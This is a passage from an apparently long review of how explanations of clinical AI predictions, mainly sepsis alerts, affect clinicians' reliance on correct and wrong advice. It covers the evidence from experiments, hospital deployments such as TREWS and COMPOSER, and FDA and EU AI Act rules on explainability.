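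A feature-based explanation of a wrong recommendation can consist of correct facts from the patient's record, so a clinician who checks them will find no errors. The prescribing rules contain medical knowledge that she could use to question the recommended drug. They had the best average result when the advice was wrong, but the difference could be due to chance.

Clinicians gained little from the correct recommendations either. Across all 12 decisions with advice, they averaged 0.356, the same as without advice. They would have scored 0.667 by copying every recommendation. The researchers had labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how reliable any one model was.

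### One explanation, different clinicians

In Nicolson and colleagues' experiment on estimating the length of pregnancy, also outside critical care, explanations helped some clinicians and hindered others. The researchers also recorded how often each clinician's estimate fell within the model's suggested range.

One clinician agreed with the model on 49 percent of the images when she saw no explanations and 98 percent when she saw them, and her average error fell by 7.1 days. She wrote that seeing where the model was looking had improved her trust. Another clinician's agreement fell from 97 to 69 percent with explanations, and that clinician's error grew by 4.4 days. Both changes are consistent with the 30 disagreements. The model was far more accurate than these clinicians, so almost anyone who followed it more often would improve. With a worse model, the first clinician's added trust would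 probably have increased her error.

When clinicians saw explanations in this experiment, they failed to move towards a better estimate about twice as often as they moved towards a worse one. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5, though this could be due to chance. Some clinicians said the highlighted areas made no sense to them. An explanation can therefore also discourage people from following good advice.

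### Do experts resist wrong advice?

One reply to these worries is that experienced clinicians can recognise a bad explanation. The main evidence is a study of skin conditions, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Nature Medicine published the final version in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

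In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were melanomas. Each saw 12 images, and the model was right about 10 of them. Everyone saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, similar images or an explanation by a language model. The table shows how much the model's help changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | Model right | Model wrong |
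|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written explanations improved accuracy more on average than the prediction alone (7.7 points against 4.8), but only because the model was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right less than about 58 percent of the time, written explanations would make them less accurate than the prediction alone would. When the model mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, the language model's explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match, which sounds like a good reason to someone without training.

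In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely diagnosis from an image. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whatever the explanation. But the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time without help, so wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points, even if they had followed it blindly. The result is therefore weak support for the claim in Columbia DBMI's article that expertise is a "firewall".

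A better test includes only clinicians who were right at first. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues did this, and nearly all its participants had finished specialist training. When the model was wrong, they gave up 17 of their 48 initially correct answers. In the intensive care simulation, senior physicians stopped unsafe doses only slightly more often than junior ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

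The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence for the firewall, because the students did the same task as the primary care physicians. A larger share of the students than of the physicians counted as deferential, meaning they were right only on images where the model was right. But each person saw only two or three images that the model got wrong, so a student who would have missed those anyway could count as deferential without following the model.

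Clinicians who resist a model's advice are not necessarily better at recognising when it is wrong. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those with no familiarity. But greater familiarity was associated with lower accuracy. Most of the recommendations were right, so a clinician who rejected nearly all of them missed more correct answers than she avoided errors.

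Explanations can help specialists on average. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9 percent with a model's predictions alone to 82.7 percent with predictions and explanations. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. The average doesn't show whether the dermatologists improved by catching the model's errors or by following its correct predictions more often.

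In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the primary care physicians gained most from the prediction alone, but its 8-point lead over the written explanation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, nevertheless presents this advantage as a finding.

### Confidence that matches correctness

An explanation that never changes a diagnosis might still be useful if it makes doctors less sure when they are wrong, because they can then order another test or call a colleague. Xu and colleagues found some support for this. Among primary care physicians with written explanations, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the model. The benefit remained when the model was wrong, whereas the other displays weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. Among people without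 medical training, written explanations also weakened that link when the model was wrong.

This is the study's best result for explanations, but a correlation shows only that confidence and accuracy rise and fall together. Physicians who are right a third of the time could be far too confident and still have a high correlation. The antidepressant experiment showed no similar benefit. Clinicians there were about as confident after wrong advice (3.62 out of 5) as after right advice (3.65), and the type of explanation made no clear difference.

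How much patients benefit depends on whether doctors act on their doubts. In the intensive care simulation, requests for a senior or second opinion rose from 40 percent before the advice to 57 percent after unsafe advice. That is encouraging for a unit with a senior doctor nearby. At night, however, the doctor treating the woman with pneumonia may have to wake someone to get a second opinion, and a reassuring map makes it easier not to ask.

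### Making clinicians think first

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on fact-checking with AI, sorts remedies for over-reliance into two groups. The first gets people to weigh the evidence themselves, for example by making them commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. The second helps them judge how reliable the system is, through explanations or a statement of its certainty.

Xu and colleagues recommend having clinicians give their own answer before they see the model's prediction. In their study, half of the participants first answered before seeing the prediction and half after, and everyone then answered a second time. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. But among physicians given written explanations, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the prediction first. This supports the recommendation, subject to the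 same doubts about how the study measured deference.

Recording their own answer first does not always stop clinicians from following a wrong prediction. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment wrote down their answers before they saw the model's, but still gave up 15 of 23 correct ones when a source seemed to support the model. The intensive care physicians also chose their doses first and still accepted some extreme ones.

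The remedy is also hard to apply to dynamic prediction. A doctor can form an opinion of an X-ray before opening the model's report, but a risk score that updates every hour may be on the screen all day. By 20:00, the doctor treating the woman with pneumonia may already have seen a dozen scores and maps. A hospital could hide them until the doctor has recorded her own view of the patient's course, but it would lose some of the early warning the system is meant to provide.

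Another idea is to make the advice less prescriptive, so that doctors have to choose for themselves. In their trial of sepsis advice, Sivaraman and colleagues gave doctors a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The single recommendation led to better decisions than the options to avoid, but no form of advice was clearly better than none. Doctors chose a best treatment in 47.9 percent of decisions with options to consider and 47.1 percent without advice.

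The lists did not make physicians more critical. Physicians shown a list chose one of its treatments in 38.5 percent of decisions, compared with 15.6 percent among physicians without advice, and they did so about as often when the list was poor. Several found conflicting options confusing. Physicians given a single recommendation also followed it regardless of its quality. But when it was poor, they often seemed to choose a similar plan, such as the recommended fluid with a different vasopressor decision, and these plans were much more often among the best.

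Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder or look at the case again, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me". These comments fit the researchers' view that weak advice can prompt reflection, though seven comments are limited evidence.

Another option is to give doctors explanations they can check. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that such explanations encouraged people to check the evidence in chest X-rays when looking for fluid around the lungs. Each X-ray was always shown with the same advice, either right or wrong, so differences between the images could account for some of the contrast between right and wrong advice. The paper also warns that the finding may not apply to tasks with several sources of evidence or without an image to go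 back to, as is the case in most of intensive care.

The measurements behind the relevance map for the woman at 20:00 are all correct, so checking them would not expose the error in her low score. A line under the map listing what the model leaves out, such as norepinephrine, urine output and the state of her skin, would direct the doctor to the evidence that contradicts the score. None of these experiments tested such a list.

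## Explanations in working hospital systems and in regulation

Several American hospitals run sepsis models on live patients, and some of these systems explain their alerts. Unlike participants in an experiment, the clinicians who use them see the same system for months, can walk over to the patient, and have other work to do.

### Stars beside the measurements in TREWS

The best-described example is TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed to detect sepsis. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed its users at a 285-bed hospital for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. The emergency department there began using TREWS in November 2017, and the other units, including intensive care, followed in March 2018.

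After an alert, a doctor opens a page in the patient's record and confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it until more information arrives. The page lists the model's measurements with their values and puts a star beside the most important ones. To choose the stars, the system replaces one value at a time with the population average and ranks the values by how much the predicted risk changes:

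importance of xᵢ = | f(X) − f(X with xᵢ set to the population average) |

This is quicker than calculating Shapley values, but it can miss measurements when they carry the same information. Suppose a model gives a high risk if either the systolic or the mean blood pressure is low, and a patient has both. Replacing either one alone leaves the risk unchanged, so neither gets a star, although low blood pressure is the reason for the score. The formula also ignores whether a value raised or lowered the risk, so a star may mark a value that lowered it. The stars don't show when a measurement mattered or whether it was rising or falling.

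The 13 doctors and seven nurses had little time to explore the feature importance. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly assumed that it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done. The clinicians did not expect that understanding the model's logic in a particular case would change their decisions.

Doctors trusted TREWS for other reasons. They had seen how it behaved with different kinds of patients, colleagues had recommended it, and some had read about its testing. One emergency doctor wanted to know about the patients in the validation study and "whether that group looks like the patients that I'm treating." Doctors also valued being able to check an alert at the bedside. After early feedback, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which gave staff something to verify but shortened the warning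 time.

The interviews are useful evidence about why people accept a system, but they cover only one hospital and the clinicians who answered the invitation. Henry and colleagues did not report how often users looked at the stars. The stars may have influenced even people who thought they had ignored them.

Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 percent of the alerts, 73 percent within three hours. Henry and colleagues put the response rate for most alert systems at between 6 and 45 percent. Thirty-eight percent of the evaluated alerts ended in confirmed sepsis, so clinicians were not agreeing with every alert. These figures measure attention more than reliance, since a careless dismissal also counts as a response.

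### Sepsis Watch, COMPOSER and eCART

Sepsis Watch is a neural network that Duke University Hospital introduced in its emergency department. It updates each patient's risk every hour and checks every five minutes whether anyone meets the criteria for sepsis, according to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025). During a six-month pilot, about 14 patients a day met the criteria, and the risk score marked seven as high-risk.

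The developers, Sendak and colleagues, argued in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2020) that making a model interpretable is not enough to make it accountable. They put more weight on defining the problem with clinicians, respecting their discretion and collecting their feedback. The review credits the pilot with better sepsis care, but the figures it gives (62 percent of patients received antibiotics within three hours and 90 percent had blood cultures) describe care before the system was in use, so they can't show an improvement.

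*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model from the University of California San Diego. COMPOSER is designed to label a case "indeterminate" when the data look unfamiliar, for example because of errors or missing values. If someone typed a temperature of 73 °C instead of 37 °C, a relevance map might colour that cell deep red, whereas COMPOSER is meant to withhold the score.

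This protects only against inputs that look unusual. If a model did not use norepinephrine, urine output or extra oxygen as inputs, this safeguard would probably not stop it from giving the woman with pneumonia a low score, because her other values are ordinary for a hospital patient.

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 6,217 patients with sepsis from before and after COMPOSER was introduced in two emergency departments, where its alerts went to nurses. Similar evidence for eCART, a University of Chicago deterioration score for ward patients, comes from comparing high-risk patients at several hospitals before and after its launch.

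### What the outcome studies compared

Most research on sepsis alerts measures only their accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), a systematic review of emergency care, found that only three of its 11 studies measured what happened to patients or their treatment after an alert went live. One of the three was a randomised trial in Thailand. The TREWS result in the table comes from another review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025).

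| System | Groups compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Patients whose alert staff acted on within three hours, and patients whose alert they did not | Hospital mortality 3.3 percentage points lower |
| COMPOSER | Patients after and before the launch | Hospital mortality 1.9 percentage points lower |
| Alert in Thailand | Patients randomly assigned to care with and without the alert | 8.3 percentage points more received antibiotics within an hour |

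In the TREWS study, nobody assigned patients to a quick or slow response. Staff may respond faster when sepsis is obvious or the unit is quiet, and either could affect survival. The result is often misread, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), for example, calls the study a trial. With COMPOSER, any other change in the two departments between 2021 and 2023 could have contributed to the lower mortality.

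None of these studies separated the effect of the explanation from that of the alert. In the TREWS comparison, the doctors of both groups of patients had access to the same starred list. In the other two, staff gained the whole system at once, including any accompanying information and the response it triggered. Isolating the explanation's effect would take a trial in which only some staff see the contributing factors and the response team stays the same.

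Mortality would be a poor outcome measure for such a trial. If 8 percent of patients with sepsis die and the explanation lowers this to 7.8 percent, the trial would need nearly 300,000 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Measuring whether doctors recognise false alarms would be much easier. Detecting a rise in correct dismissals from 60 to 65 percent would take about 1,500 false alarms per group, or somewhat more because the same doctors would judge many of them. The five hospitals with TREWS had enough alerts for this within two years, though independent reviewers would have to establish which were false.

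### From a vignette to a ward

Participants in an experiment see each case once and are asked to think about it, whereas on a ward the same alert may return all day. The rule-based alert that TREWS replaced irritated one doctor because "it kept telling you to reorder lactate" whenever the doctor opened the chart, even after recording that the patient didn't have sepsis.

The widely used Epic Sepsis Model shows that explanations might matter little after enough false alarms. An independent validation found that it caught 33 percent of sepsis cases and that only 12 percent of its alerts were right. A doctor who read an explanation with every alert would read about eight for each patient who had sepsis. At one large health system, staff acknowledged 13 percent of the model's alerts in 2023. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes the difference from TREWS largely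 to the involvement of nurses and doctors in designing TREWS, though it accepts that the two systems differ in many other ways. The TREWS figure also measures evaluations entered rather than alerts acknowledged, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

Nurses and doctors also need different things from an alert. COMPOSER's alerts go to nurses, who can repeat the measurements and call a doctor but usually can't prescribe the treatment. A nurse might use a list of factors mainly to persuade the doctor on the phone, by saying that the woman needs 45 percent oxygen and has passed only 15 mL of urine in an hour. Both facts are useful whether or not they explain the model's score. In the TREWS interviews, emergency nurses described using alerts to get patients seen sooner, which doesn't require an explanation.

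After a handover, a clinician may see a colleague's judgement without the explanation it was based on. Suppose the day doctor dismisses an alert at 14:00 because the woman's lactate has fallen to 2.4. The night doctor finds the dismissal at 20:00. By then the patient's lactate has stopped falling and her norepinephrine dose has nearly doubled since the alert. The night doctor needs to see what has changed since the dismissal, but an ordinary relevance map explains only the current score. Research on sepsis displays has focused on visual information and neglected how teams work, according to *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*.

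Explanations may matter less as doctors become familiar with a system. A doctor who has seen 50 alerts may know that the system often reacts to patients recovering from surgery, and may stop opening the list of factors. This saves time, but experience with one version of a model can mislead after the model is updated or the patients change. Several TREWS users worried about a broader effect, and one had seen colleagues let a tool tell them what to do "and stop assessing".

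### Independent review in the United States

American law treats much clinical software as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software for health professionals if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and measuring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
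3. It supports professionals with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables them to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier. It recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the inputs and describing in plain language how they built and tested the software and on which patients. It also recommends that the output include notice of missing or unexpected values. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because doctors can't find out which key variables influenced its recommendations.

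A relevance map can't exempt an urgent deterioration alert, because the FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion. It reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also reasons that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which includes failing to act because no prompt appeared. The TREWS users' lack of time for feature importance supports the FDA's reasoning about time.

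The guidance classes as devices two examples that closely match the systems in hospitals, a sepsis alarm and software that analyses hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate to warn of deterioration. The deterioration software also fails the first criterion, because the FDA counts repeated measurements of this kind as a pattern. The data that let a model follow a patient's course can therefore be enough to make it a device.

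The fourth criterion is a condition for avoiding device regulation. It isn't a general duty to explain predictions, because the guidance doesn't set out what explanation a device must provide. Devices are subject to the FDA's ordinary oversight of safety and effectiveness.

It remains unclear which software counts as "time-critical." The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates the risk of future heart problems from a few ordinary facts, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted an event within 24 hours. Britsch and colleagues' daily estimate of 48-hour mortality is harder to classify. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA moved its limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth without defining the term or changing its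 overall approach.

### Transparency and oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers and users of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Three of its articles concern explanations:

- Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
- Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide not to use it.
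- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them badly.

Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account, but neither it nor Article 13 requires a particular method such as SHAP. As Abgrall and colleagues point out, the Act does not specify a level of explainability. A developer might therefore satisfy Article 13 with clear instructions, test results and a statement of the system's limits. Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since people can know about it and still follow wrong advice.

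Article 86 entitles patients, rather than clinicians, to learn what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage. A sepsis score that is high-risk only because it is a medical device falls under Annex I instead, so a patient with such a score has no right to an explanation under this article. The EU's data protection law also requires information about some automated decisions, though Abgrall and colleagues describe considerable debate about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

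Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, confirms the later date for AI in medical devices. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only after a significant change in design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

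The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter and so appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems don't start until December 2027. It is unclear whether a patient could use the right before then.

Medical devices may become exempt from these requirements before they take effect. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed keeping AI medical devices within the Act but exempting them from its high-risk requirements, according to *AI in Medicine* from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center. The Commission could add similar requirements to the device rules later. The proposal is part of a wider reform, which the European Parliament's health committee largely kept, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.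 The full Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

Campaigners had already opposed a similar change during negotiations over the July regulation. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful high-risk obligations, and that copying the obligations into the device rules would not close the gap. The July regulation moved machinery out of the main regime but left medical devices in it.

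### Should every prediction need an explanation?

Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act requires a relevance map. Some doctors and ethicists think the law should require an explanation of each prediction, because the doctor is responsible for each patient. Validation measures how often a model is right across thousands of people, but any one patient may be an exception. A doctor who can't question the score can only follow it or ignore it, and can't tell the family why it should count in a decision about treatment.

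Explanations have also exposed serious faults in models. Abgrall and colleagues describe models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays but relied partly on the patient's position and on letters marking the side of the body. Such a model could do well in testing but fail at a hospital that labels its images differently.

These arguments show that someone should examine the model, but not that the doctor needs an explanation with every score. Researchers found the X-ray faults by studying the models with special tools and plenty of time. Clinicians in the American pneumonia experiment mostly kept following biased predictions even when heatmaps exposed the bias. The doctor at 20:00 can question a low score by examining the woman, as TREWS users did with alerts.

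In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue against requiring explanations, because current methods cannot assure a doctor that a single prediction is right. A method may misdescribe the model, and even an accurate heatmap shows which area influenced the prediction but not what in that area mattered. The viewer supplies a medical reason, which may not be what the model used. Likewise, a red lactate cell on a relevance map shows that lactate influenced the prediction but leaves the clinician to guess why.

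They recommend thorough validation instead, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data, because it directly measures whether the predictions are good. They still consider explanations useful for developers and auditors looking for faults across many cases. Abgrall and colleagues give the example of the Hypotension Prediction Index, which forecasts low blood pressure from the shape of the arterial pressure wave and which doctors use without a simple explanation. They also note that doctors themselves often can't fully explain why they admit one patient to intensive care and not another.

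The Epic model is the best reply to this position, because hospitals had adopted it widely before independent researchers found how poorly it performed. Its apparent accuracy also depended on when it was tested. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, it identified high-risk patients 87 percent of the time using all the data, but only 53 percent using data from before staff ordered a blood culture. If these figures are AUROC values, as they appear to be, the second is barely better than guessing. The model had largely learned to recognise that doctors already suspected sepsis. Researchers have to think of that possibility before they can test for it, and an explanation that ranks doctors' orders near the top can suggest it.

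This reply shows that validation must be local, repeated and carefully timed. It supports giving explanations to the people who test models, but it doesn't show that explanations would help a doctor at night. Ghassemi and colleagues have the better argument on the narrower question of what the law should require for each prediction, because explanations have so far not reliably exposed individual errors.

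To take responsibility for using a model, doctors still need to know what data it uses, which of the patient's values are missing, and how well it worked on similar patients. The FDA already recommends much of this for exempt software, and the emergency doctor who used TREWS asked for some of it. An inspector could also check this information fairly easily by comparing a list of inputs with the software, whereas researchers have no agreed test for whether a relevance map is faithful.
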